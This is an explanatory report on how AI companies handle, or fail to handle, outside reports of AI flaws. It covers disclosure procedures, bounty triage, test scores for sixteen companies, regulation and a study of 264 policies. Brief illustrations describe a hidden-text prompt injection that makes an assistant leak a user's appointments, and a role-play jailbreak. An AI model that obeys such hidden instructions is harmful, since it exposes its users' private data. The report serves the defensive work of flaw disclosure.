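# Why reports of AI vulnerabilities often go unanswered

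## How a report of an AI flaw is meant to be handled

People outside AI companies often find faults in AI products, and many try to report them to the company. A customer might see part of a stranger's conversation in her chatbot window, or a researcher might find a phrasing that gets a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. Software makers have handled such reports for about thirty years through a procedure known as coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Several large AI developers have adopted this procedure and use the outside firms that help run it. Some reports of AI flaws get through, but others meet with silence, an automatic reply, a referral to the wrong department or a notice that the company does not accept reports of that kind.

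### One report from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a graduate student uses an AI assistant that can read her shared documents and calendar. She finds that if a document contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to paste the user's next appointment into a public comment, the assistant follows it. Anyone who can get a victim to open such a document could learn where that person will be next. The student is an outside researcher because she neither works for the assistant's maker nor has a contract with it.

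Someone who finds a flaw must first work out where to report it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK advise companies to publish a disclosure policy (the rules for reporting flaws) and to put their contact details in a file on their website called security.txt (*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, 2026). They also advise keeping these reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. AI developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem, according to *FLARE-AI*, a survey of twelve reporting systems by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026). Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed. The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields.

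If the form she finds belongs to a bounty platform, the first reader probably won't work for the AI company. Companies pay platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd to host disclosure programmes and often to do the triage, which means checking whether each report is real, in scope and urgent. (Programmes that pay for accepted reports are called bug bounties, but not all programmes pay.) *How Hai Triage Works* describes a paid HackerOne service in which an AI agent reviews each new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The agent may forward the report to HackerOne's analysts with an automatic acknowledgement, or leave it for a human to sort. If it has enough information and confidence, it can also ask the student for more detail or close the report before any person has read it, marking it as a duplicate, spam, merely informative or not applicable.

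A reviewer next checks the report against the programme's scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw that the company accepts. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* tells reviewers who reject a report as out of scope to cite the specific line of the rules. The student's report should pass, since it concerns private data, unless the rules exclude hidden instructions or the reviewer mistakes it for a complaint about something odd the model wrote.

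An analyst then tries to reproduce the problem. On HackerOne, this can take several rounds of questions to the reporter. If the analyst succeeds, they write up the steps and the likely impact for the company, and suggest a payment and a severity rating. The rating uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy an attack is and how much damage it does.

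The report normally reaches the company's own queue for action only at this point. Platform staff cannot repair the product, so the company's security engineers have to find whoever can. At GitLab, a software company that publishes its internal handbook, the people involved include the security engineers and the product manager and engineering manager of the affected feature, according to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*. For the student's report, the right team might be the one that built the document reader, connected the calendar or trains the model, and each could reasonably say that another was responsible.

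CISA advises companies to let the researcher check a fix once it is ready, and to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. The company and the researcher then agree on a date and publish. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, lists roles in publication for the finder, the company and any coordinator. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC itself, is a third party that steps in when a company doesn't answer or when too many companies are involved.

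The customary delay before publication is 90 days, but it is negotiable and getting shorter. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut the window for flaws it reports to others to 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the new deadlines apply in 2027, as AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

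At publication, a vulnerability may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone affected can tell they are discussing the same problem. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within its rules. CISA's sample wording covers only legal action, but someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account can also lose the account. CISA advises companies against imposing blanket non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which are contracts that bar researchers from talking about their findings.

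### Flaws, vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The student found a prompt injection. This is an instruction hidden in content that an AI system reads, which the system then follows against its user's interest. In a harmless example, invisible text on a web page makes an assistant end its summary with a remark about otters.

A jailbreak is an input from a user that makes a model give answers its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. For example, a story-writing bot that normally won't swear does so when a user asks for a pirate character. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

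A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break security. For example, a chat service has a vulnerability if changing one digit in the web address of a saved chat shows the title of someone else's chat. This is a conventional web vulnerability that doesn't involve AI. "Flaw" is the broadest of these terms and covers any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied safety or security policy. A museum's chatbot for small children has a flaw if it recommends a horror film, even if nobody attacked it.

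How a recipient defines a vulnerability affects which reports it accepts. CERT/CC defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Longpre and colleagues define "flaw" in nearly the same words but add safety and other undesirable effects, and much of the trouble over scope comes from that addition. The CVE programme's definition is narrower. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites it as requiring harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The swearing pirate leaks nothing, alters no data and takes nothing offline, so a reviewer using this definition can close the report in good faith.

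Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, defines security vulnerabilities differently. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term for reproducible problems that most people agree are undesirable, that could soon give malicious users real help, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. The policy includes universal jailbreaks but puts most other problems with model behaviour in a separate class. The sender of a report can therefore consider a universal jailbreak a security problem while the recipient treats it as a content problem.

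### Where a software procedure fits models badly

Reproducing the flaw is the first stage that becomes harder with AI. Many software bugs appear every time someone follows the steps, but a model can respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. Suppose the student's hidden line works one time in five. If the runs are independent, an analyst who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing nothing (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Ten tries would cut that chance to about 11%. "Not reproducible" is a standard reason for rejection on Bugcrowd. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports about a model's output state how often the bad output appears. This helps, but it makes more work for the reporter and is useful only if the analyst runs the test more than once or twice.

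Even after measuring how often a fault occurs, people still have to decide how often is too often. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report that describes an easy way past the filter is valuable. Some faults are unacceptable even once, while others matter only when they happen often. They think people have to judge case by case which kind a fault is, and two honest reviewers may well disagree.

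Repairing an AI flaw also differs from repairing an ordinary bug. A programmer can usually find the lines of code that cause an ordinary bug, but a model may have no such lines. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose as possible remedies. But an AI product is also software, so engineers can fix some flaws without changing the model. They could deal with the student's report by removing the assistant's permission to post public comments. The pirate trick is harder to fix, because a filter for swear words would hide the symptom but leave the trick working for other requests.

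Most consumers also use models that run on the company's servers, where they can't see which version they have. Once the company fixes a problem, the researcher can no longer reproduce it and may struggle to show that it existed. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that CVE numbers for hosted services were rare. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, yet most of the forms ask for little more than the model's name. As a result, some reports lack the details needed to reproduce the problem.

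A flaw in one AI model often turns up in others, so a report may need to reach many companies. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute points out that a reporter who spots a problem in one system isn't checking all the other vendors for it. Software has the same difficulty with shared components, which is one reason coordinators exist. But AI companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify the others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to send one report to everybody concerned, but at its release in July 2026 it was a demo that delivered to a few organisations.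 CERT/CC also warns that a leak becomes more likely with every party that knows about a flaw and every week they have to keep it secret.

### Six ways a report can end

The table sorts reports by outcome. The last column uses invented numbers to show how much a "response rate" depends on what one counts.

| Outcome | Meaning | Of 100 imaginary reports |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | Nothing comes back before the count closes | 20 |
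| Automatic reply only | A machine-written acknowledgement, then nothing | 30 |
| Sent to the wrong department | Staff refer the reporter to a team that cannot deal with the flaw | 10 |
| Closed as out of scope | The company or platform declines because its rules do not cover the product or the kind of flaw | 15 |
| Accepted but not fixed | The company agrees that the flaw is real, and the flaw remains | 15 |
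| Fixed | The company changes something and the flaw stops working | 10 |

If any message counts as a response, this company responds to 80% of reports. Without the automatic replies the figure is 50%, and without the misdirected reports it is 40%. The company accepts 25% and fixes 10%. All of these figures are defensible for the same inbox. HackerOne uses the most generous count. The automatic first message counts towards the response-time target, so a programme can meet its target before a person has looked at anything.

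Whether a report counts as unanswered depends on how long one waits for a reply. CISA suggests two to three business days for an acknowledgement, and Bugcrowd advises researchers to send a polite inquiry if they have heard nothing by the seventh business day. More reports will count as unanswered after a week than after three months.

The platforms' labels don't exactly match the table. Bugcrowd uses "informational" for reports that its reviewers can reproduce but the company will not fix, and counts them as accepted. HackerOne has a nearly identical label, "informative", but lists it among the ways to close an invalid report, and invalid reports can hurt a researcher's reputation score. Acceptance counts from the two platforms are therefore not comparable. The six outcomes exclude duplicates and incorrect reports, because a company is right to reject them.

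A company can also repair a flaw without telling anyone, which security people call a silent fix. The researcher, having had no reply, tries the trick again some weeks later and finds that it has stopped working. With a hosted model, she can't easily tell whether somebody acted on her report, an unrelated update changed the behaviour, or her attempts failed by chance. For someone tracking reports from outside the company, the safest record is "no reply", with a note that the trick stopped working.

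### What published complaints can show

Much of what the public knows about failed reports comes from researchers who were angry or worried enough to write about them. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre says that finding an AI flaw usually leads to either a discreet email to the developer that nobody sees again or a public shaming on social media. Neither the emails nor the social media posts provide a representative sample of failed reports.

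Suppose a company fixes 900 of 1,000 reported flaws and ignores the other 100. If one in fifty of the researchers whose flaws were fixed writes about it, and three in ten of the ignored researchers do, the public will find 18 success stories and 30 complaints. Ignored reports would then be 10% of all reports but over 60% of the published accounts. These proportions are made up, but published accounts almost certainly overstate how often reports are ignored, because a researcher whose report went smoothly has little to write about unless the flaw itself is interesting.

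The total number of failures may still be higher than the complaints suggest. NDAs keep some researchers from publishing their accounts, and others give up without complaining publicly. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, so no company has a record of a report. Published complaints can therefore support claims about how a particular report went wrong, especially when the researcher includes the dates and replies, but they can't establish a failure rate. Measuring that rate requires sending reports to a list of companies chosen in advance and counting every result, including the unremarkable ones.

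## Test reports sent to companies that had promised a channel

In February 2024 Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, checked whether AI companies could receive the vulnerability reports they had told the US and UK governments they would welcome. He reviewed each company's process and then submitted test reports. In *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting going?* (2024), he scored sixteen organisations out of 20. Twelve scored less than a company would have earned just by listing an email address and answering messages.

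Jones worked from the list of companies that had promised a reporting channel, so his results don't depend on which researchers complained. They probably make the industry look slightly better than it is, since companies that made no promise have less reason to set up a channel.

### What the companies had promised

Seven companies signed the US government's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). All fifteen agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclosed weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to add their AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. The companies intended these promises to last until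 regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

In the UK, each company wrote its own commitments, and the government described what it hoped to see in each area. For cybersecurity, it wanted researchers to have a way to report vulnerabilities and a legal safe harbour for doing so. For problems with the models themselves, it wanted clear, user-friendly and publicly described processes, and it stressed that these should "function effectively". Jones calls such problems "model vulnerabilities" and, following a UK government paper, includes jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias and even general performance issues, so his category is nearly as broad as "flaw".

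The US text concerns rewards, while the UK text concerns a working channel, and Jones's test is much closer to the UK text. Eight of the companies he scored had made only the US promise. Palantir's low score is good evidence that an outside researcher would have had trouble reaching it, but weaker evidence that it broke its promise, because a company could in principle keep the US promise by running a contest once a year. A reader commented under the post that Jones should have tracked whether each company offered a bug bounty, which the US text names.

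### The scores

Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, appear separately because one made the US commitments and the other the UK ones.

| Organisation | Commitments | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | US (July) | 20 |
| Nvidia | US (September) | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | UK | 18 |
| Microsoft | US (July), UK | 18 |
| Inflection | US (July), UK | 16 |
| Meta | US (July), UK | 14 |
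| Anthropic | US (July), UK | 13 |
| Cohere | US (September) | 12 |
| OpenAI | US (July), UK | 12 |
| Salesforce | US (September) | 9 |
| Adobe | US (September) | 6 |
| Amazon | US (July), UK | 6 |
| IBM | US (September) | 5 |
| Palantir | US (September) | 5 |
| Scale AI | US (September) | 4 |
| Stability AI | US (September) | 1 |

The median score is 12 and the average is about 11. According to Jones, listing a contact email and responding to queries would have scored 17, enough to reach the top five. That leaves at most three points for anything more ambitious, so the test was easy. It also means that each of the twelve organisations below 17 fell short on one or both of those basics for at least one kind of report.

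The July signatories did much better than the September ones, averaging about 14 against 8. Without Nvidia, the September average drops to 6. The later group had two months less to prepare, which seems too little to explain the gap. Several of the September companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose staff can call an account manager when something goes wrong, so they may have had less practice handling reports from strangers. Amazon is an exception to the pattern, since it signed in July and scored 6.

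Google paid for reports about model behaviour, and Jones found Nvidia's contact point for such reports exceptionally clear and easy to use. The White House commitments seem to have had some effect at Google. Crisp and Keller (2023), in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, wrote that the company had expanded its bounty programme to AI partly to carry them out.

Most reports to Google's AI bug bounty programme did not lead to a fix. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, counted more than 140 reports about generative AI products in the programme's first year, and more than $50,000 in rewards. About one report in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to mitigate the problem. Google's wider bounty programme has a similar rate, so the low share probably reflects the kind of reports that bounty programmes generally receive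 more than any reluctance to fix AI problems.

Jones was one person testing at one moment, and his sample was small enough for luck to matter a lot. If every organisation on the list answered 70% of reports, and each received a single message, about five of the sixteen would fail to reply by chance alone. The exact ranking in the middle of the table therefore means little, but luck is a poor explanation for a company that lists no usable contact at all.

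Jones also sent test messages rather than real flaws, which could bias the result in either direction. A security team might reasonably give low priority to a message that contains no real problem. But someone can also answer a test message in a minute, without reproducing anything or arguing about severity. A company could therefore pass the test if a person read the inbox, even if that person could not get a model fixed.

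### How a report ends up with sales or customer service

Each of Jones's scores is a single total, so a 5 could reflect a missing address, an unanswered message or a reply from the wrong department. A reply from the wrong department can easily happen by accident, because most companies without a channel for reporting flaws still have a general contact form and a support desk, and a determined reporter will use whichever they can find.

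If the only form on the company's website is for business enquiries, the student who found that an assistant would follow hidden instructions in a document may have to give her employer's name, the number of staff and the product she wants to buy. Her report then goes into a system that the sales team uses to rank potential customers. A salesperson sees a student with no budget and either offers her a product demonstration or closes the enquiry, both of which are reasonable responses for someone whose job is to sell software.

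A support desk fails differently because its staff, or the chatbot that answers first, work from scripts for billing, passwords and outages. The student's message matches none of them, so the agent asks for her account number, suggests that she start a new conversation and thanks her for the feedback. The agent may not know that the company has a security team, and has little reason to look for the right engineer if managers judge the desk by how quickly it closes tickets. The company's records will show a prompt reply and a resolved ticket, even though no engineer has seen the report.

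Reports about model behaviour are especially easy to misplace like this. A report of a conventional web vulnerability usually contains technical terms that even an untrained reader will recognise as a security matter, but "Your assistant did something it shouldn't have" looks like the complaints a support desk receives all day. This may partly explain why companies in Jones's test handled cybersecurity reports much better than reports about models.

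Jones also found that companies with one procedure for both kinds of report scored higher. He suggests that existing security processes have had more testing in practice, or that companies take them more seriously. It may also be that one attentive person handling a single inbox can raise the score for both. A shared inbox also means that reporters don't have to decide which kind of problem they have found.

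Fast response targets don't help when a report can't get into the security queue. Adobe's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Policy* sets a target of one business day for a first response and two for triage, but these targets cover only people who report through the programme. Adobe could have met them and still received the 6 that Jones gave it if the programme had no obvious place for a flaw in a model. Adobe has since extended its bounty programme to AI features and invites researchers to look for prompt injection.

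### Why the press office was easier to find

Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, and each was a simple email address. He takes this to suggest that companies can set up a transparent contact process when they have a greater commercial incentive.

This is probably partly right. A journalist who gets no answer can publish an article saying so the next morning, and executives will read it. Most people who report a jailbreak have no such audience. But the comparison is about how easy it is to find an address, which is a lower standard than whether writing to it gets a useful answer.

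The Brennan Center (2025) published emails that offer a small check on the second part. In December 2024 someone wrote to Amazon's press address to request a statement on the voluntary commitments by 16 January. A press officer replied. A colleague later wrote that the team was still waiting for information because of several unexpected absences, and promised a response by the following Tuesday. So a company that scored 6 for flaw reports had people answering its press inbox, but a question that needed input from elsewhere in the company was still delayed. This is only one exchange, but flaw reports nearly always need such input, unlike many press enquiries.

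Commercial incentive is also hard to separate from habit. A leak of customer data harms a company more than an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, which could explain why security reports fare better. But security researchers also have decades of practice and established institutions. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* contrasts the safe harbours, reporting systems and rewards that exist for security flaws with their near absence for other AI flaws. Longpre told Stanford HAI that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either. If that is right, years of outside pressure did much to create today's security inboxes, and may have created the commercial incentive too.

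Neither theory explains the scores of IBM and Inflection well. IBM, which is more than a century old and sells security services, scored 5, while Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022, scored 16. A company's age and its exposure to bad publicity may matter less than whether a specific employee is assigned to read the inbox. Jones's scores can't establish this, but they are evidence against the idea that a good channel is expensive, since a young company came close to having one.

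### The same channels in 2026

Jones's test is now almost three years old and describes these companies as they were a few months after signing. Most later reviewers have read what companies publish without writing to them. In 2024, almost a year after the July signing, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few signatories had kept their promise to encourage outside discovery and reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reached a similar conclusion about the commitments as a whole.

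A company's public disclosures can look better than its response to a test message, so its overall record on its commitments is a poor guide to whether it will answer a researcher. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about all eight US commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. In Jones's narrower test, which involved writing to the company, OpenAI got 12 out of 20. The two exercises measured different things. They also took place at different times, so OpenAI may have improved in between.

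The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes it about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies. One of the 37 indicators covers bug bounties, with a focus on model behaviour. The table shows each company's overall grade and what the institute recorded about its bug bounty programme.

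| Company | Overall grade | Reports about model behaviour | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Private programme covering harmful biological questions | Not specified |
| OpenAI | C | Biological risks in GPT-5.5 only, April to June 2026 | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | C | Open programme for AI vulnerabilities and abuse | "Promptly", with no number of days |
| Meta | D+ | Privacy and security issues only, such as extracting training data | None listed |
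| Z.ai | D- | No public programme found | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No public programme found | None |
| xAI | F | Explicitly out of scope | About 1 day to triage, 3 weeks to resolve |
| DeepSeek | F | No public programme found | None |
| Mistral | F | No public programme found | None |

xAI is the only company that gives response times in days or weeks, but these apply to conventional security vulnerabilities, and it does not accept reports about model behaviour. Of the companies that do accept such reports, Google promises to respond promptly and fix bugs in "a sensible timeframe", and the others give no time. But Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

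The grades are a very weak measure of whether companies answer reports. Bounties are one of six indicators in the index's risk assessment domain, the experts chose their own weights within each domain, and the overall grade averages six domains. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and a company survey, and acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies claim. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without reading the reports it receives.

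None of the five companies at the bottom of the table was in Jones's test, so the index can't show whether they have got better or worse. The four that were tested now generally offer more money, but to a narrower group of people. Anthropic, for example, offers up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, but only to members of a private programme. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Gleave named OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

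### What the law now requires

The companies that signed in 2023 expected regulation to eventually replace their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had set up a durable alternative. Rules on reporting now exist, but they mostly cover what a company must tell the authorities.

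The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to what Jones was testing. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Commitment 9 requires signatories to let users, developers who build on their models and other third parties report incidents through clear channels. Signatories must then report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The timetable doesn't include a reply to the person who reported the incident.

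The word "incident" also excludes much of what outside researchers find. A hidden instruction that has exposed somebody's medical appointments may be a reportable incident, but if a researcher has only shown on her own account that it could, she has found a flaw and arguably no incident has happened yet. Measure 3.5 of the code mentions bug bounties as an example of how a developer might monitor a model after release, so a company can sign the code without running one. The Future of Life Institute lists no other rule beside its bounty indicator, although it cites AI laws from California, New York and Illinois elsewhere in the index.

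The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers products with digital elements. It more clearly covers an AI assistant built into an app or device than a chatbot that people use only through a website. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, with deadlines at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Manufacturers send these reports through a national computer security incident response team. The duty to report a vulnerability applies only once attackers are actively exploiting it, so a researcher's report of an unexploited flaw does not trigger it.

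From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports. That would meet the first half of Jones's 17-point standard, the listed address, at least for security vulnerabilities in products the Act covers. The Act sets no deadline for replying to reports sent to that address.

China's rules go further on this one point. Article 15 of its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services requires providers to open a convenient channel for public complaints, publish time limits for responding, and tell people the outcome. The article covers public complaints in general, and a provider might well decide that a technical report of a jailbreak isn't one. But a Chinese user who reports a chatbot's unlawful answer has a legal claim to a reply, while a European researcher who reports a working prompt injection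 does not.

Vulnerability disclosure laws may take years to change what companies do. Makers of internet-connected household devices faced such rules before AI developers did. Rogers, in *Governments Across The World Are Mandating Vulnerability Disclosure*, described the fifth annual survey of those makers by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. The survey found that companies were still failing to give security researchers a way to report vulnerabilities, even as governments brought in laws requiring one.

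## What 264 AI companies say they will accept

Most AI companies have made no promise to a government about flaw reports, so an outside researcher can rely only on the rules on their websites. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected those rules for 264 companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a University of Edinburgh paper accepted at USENIX Security 2026, an academic computer security conference. They sent no reports, so their figures cover only what companies promise, unlike Jones's scores, which are based on what sixteen organisations did when he wrote to them.

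### How the researchers collected and read the policies

The companies came from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Gartner is a market research firm whose clients use the lists to decide what to buy. The sample excluded businesses that had only put a chatbot on their website. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to smaller firms that build niche products from other companies' AI.

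The researchers looked for each company's policy on reporting flaws in security.txt files, on three bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site. They found a way to report flaws at 168 of the 264 companies, though 21 of those offered only an email address or similar contact with no formal process. They found nothing at the other 96. They may have missed a few channels, but someone with a flaw to report would probably search less thoroughly.

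The researchers divided the 168 policies into fifteen standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they extracted 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest.

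To see how the rules had changed, the researchers retrieved old versions of these 48 companies' policies from the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' change logs. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded reports about its AI. More than half of the changes concerned scope or the kinds of flaw a company accepts, and additions outnumbered exclusions two to one.

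Companies often addressed a type of attack years after researchers had described it. In 2016, academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by sending it many queries. Google and Microsoft were the first companies to explicitly include such attacks in scope, in 2023. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection, but the study's dates for it are questionable, because Piao and colleagues credit Asana, which makes project management software, with accepting prompt injection in 2020, and the term only came into use in 2022.

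### Few companies refuse, but most don't mention AI

Piao and colleagues found that 46 of the 264 companies explain how to report AI flaws, and 115 accept security reports without mentioning AI. They call the remaining 103 "restrictive", which is misleading because only seven of those explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96, or 36% of the sample, have no channel for reports of any kind.

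The study's other headline figure is that 18% of companies, or 48, mention AI risks. The groups don't quite match this, since the 46 companies that explain and the seven that refuse add up to 53, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had no AI rules in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code on a user's machine. Another 49 of the 115 companies host their policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms let a reporter choose an AI category. The student with the hidden calendar instruction could select "prompt injection" on such a form and still not know whether the company would accept her report.

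The 36% figure also counts a small analytics firm the same as OpenAI. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. The share with no channel rose to 68% among data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular chatbot can therefore usually find somewhere to report it. Reporting is harder for the many products built on other companies' models, because the person may not know whose model is at fault.

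### What is in scope

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table shows eight of their eighteen categories. Data poisoning means corrupting the material a model learns from, and authorisation flaws let someone do things their account shouldn't allow.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
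| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination.

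Only eleven of the 264 companies mention jailbreaking, and if two of the eight that exclude it accepted it instead, the share in scope would rise from 27% to 45%. The hallucination figure would double if one company made the same switch. The table therefore can't support a claim such as "a quarter of AI companies accept jailbreaks", since nearly all of them don't mention jailbreaks.

The overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. When policies describe a flaw by the damage it does to data or systems, they put it in scope 29 times out of 32. Attacks on the model itself are in scope 40 times out of 58, and problems with an AI feature's output, such as harmful answers, are in scope 25 times out of 50.

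This suggests that a report's wording can affect how a company responds. If the student writes that an attacker can read other people's appointments, she is describing a data leak, and every policy that addresses data leaks accepts them. If she writes that she got the assistant to ignore its instructions, a hurried reviewer may mistake the problem for a jailbreak. Reviewers have made this mistake, for example with a report of data theft from Claude.

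The flaws that companies accept reports about are also quite different from the AI failures that make the news. Piao and colleagues estimate that only 5% of companies accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, although these problems accounted for 41% of the public incidents that the researchers linked to companies in their sample. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on media coverage, so it probably overstates how common these problems are relative to less publicized security breaches. Even so, a member of the public who notices a chatbot treating people unfairly will rarely find a disclosure policy that covers it.

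### The reasons companies give for excluding flaws

Some of the companies that exclude AI flaws explain why. The most common reason, given by eight companies, is that the flaws have no demonstrable impact. Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". This is a good reason to reject the swearing pirate, but a much worse one to reject a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the harm would happen later and outside the software, and no responsible researcher would demonstrate it.

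Companies can grade the impact of a jailbreak before it hurts anyone. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would score jailbreaks partly by how much capability they give an attacker and how easily someone could turn them into a weapon, according to Quartz (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task, SecurityBrief UK reported. The draft covers hacking, but a similar test would let a reviewer close the pirate report and keep the weapon report.

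Seven companies say that what the researcher found is expected behaviour. Skyscanner, a travel search company, describes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models" (large language models). But a company can expect a behaviour without wanting it. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling of abusive text. That comparison works for a product whose maker never promised to prevent abuse, but it fits poorly when a developer has trained a model to refuse a request, because the training shows that the developer didn't want the model to answer.

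Five companies exclude flaws that reviewers can't reproduce. Meta, for example, excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Engineers need to see a problem to fix it, but how often an attack works is a poor measure of its danger. OpenAI's newer rules require a prompt injection to work at least half the time. If the student's instruction works one time in five, it fails that test, but an attacker who got 1,000 people's assistants to read the document would learn the next appointments of about 200 people.

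A fixed threshold also leaves borderline reports to chance. If an attack works half the time, an analyst who tries it ten times will see fewer than five successes about 38% of the time. OpenAI's number is still more useful to a researcher than Meta's "consistently", because she can test the attack herself and estimate whether it meets the threshold before writing the report.

Two companies argue that they can't patch these flaws, which OpenAI says "cannot be fixed directly". But even if engineers can't correct the model itself, they can often add a filter or limit what the model is allowed to do. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks to test and improve its filters. The argument could justify not paying for every jailbreak separately, since a thousand different prompts may exploit the same weakness, but it doesn't explain why a company wouldn't want to know about them.

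Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Web security programmes have long excluded bugs that let people attack only themselves, and this reasoning extends the same idea to chatbots. It distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections, where the victim is somebody else, and may help explain why companies accept prompt injections so much more often. But it doesn't account for harm to people who aren't using the product, such as those who receive convincing fraudulent emails that a jailbreak helped someone write.

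Google adds that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. That is probably right, but no company can prevent every break-in to its servers either, and most still want to hear about each one.

### The unpaid safety address

Eight companies excluded AI flaws from their reward programmes but gave researchers another way to report them. Piao and colleagues call this a back channel, which can be a web form, a reporting button in the app or an email address for safety matters. At the time of the study, the eight included OpenAI, Dropbox, Cohere, Canva and GitHub, and none paid for reports sent this way.

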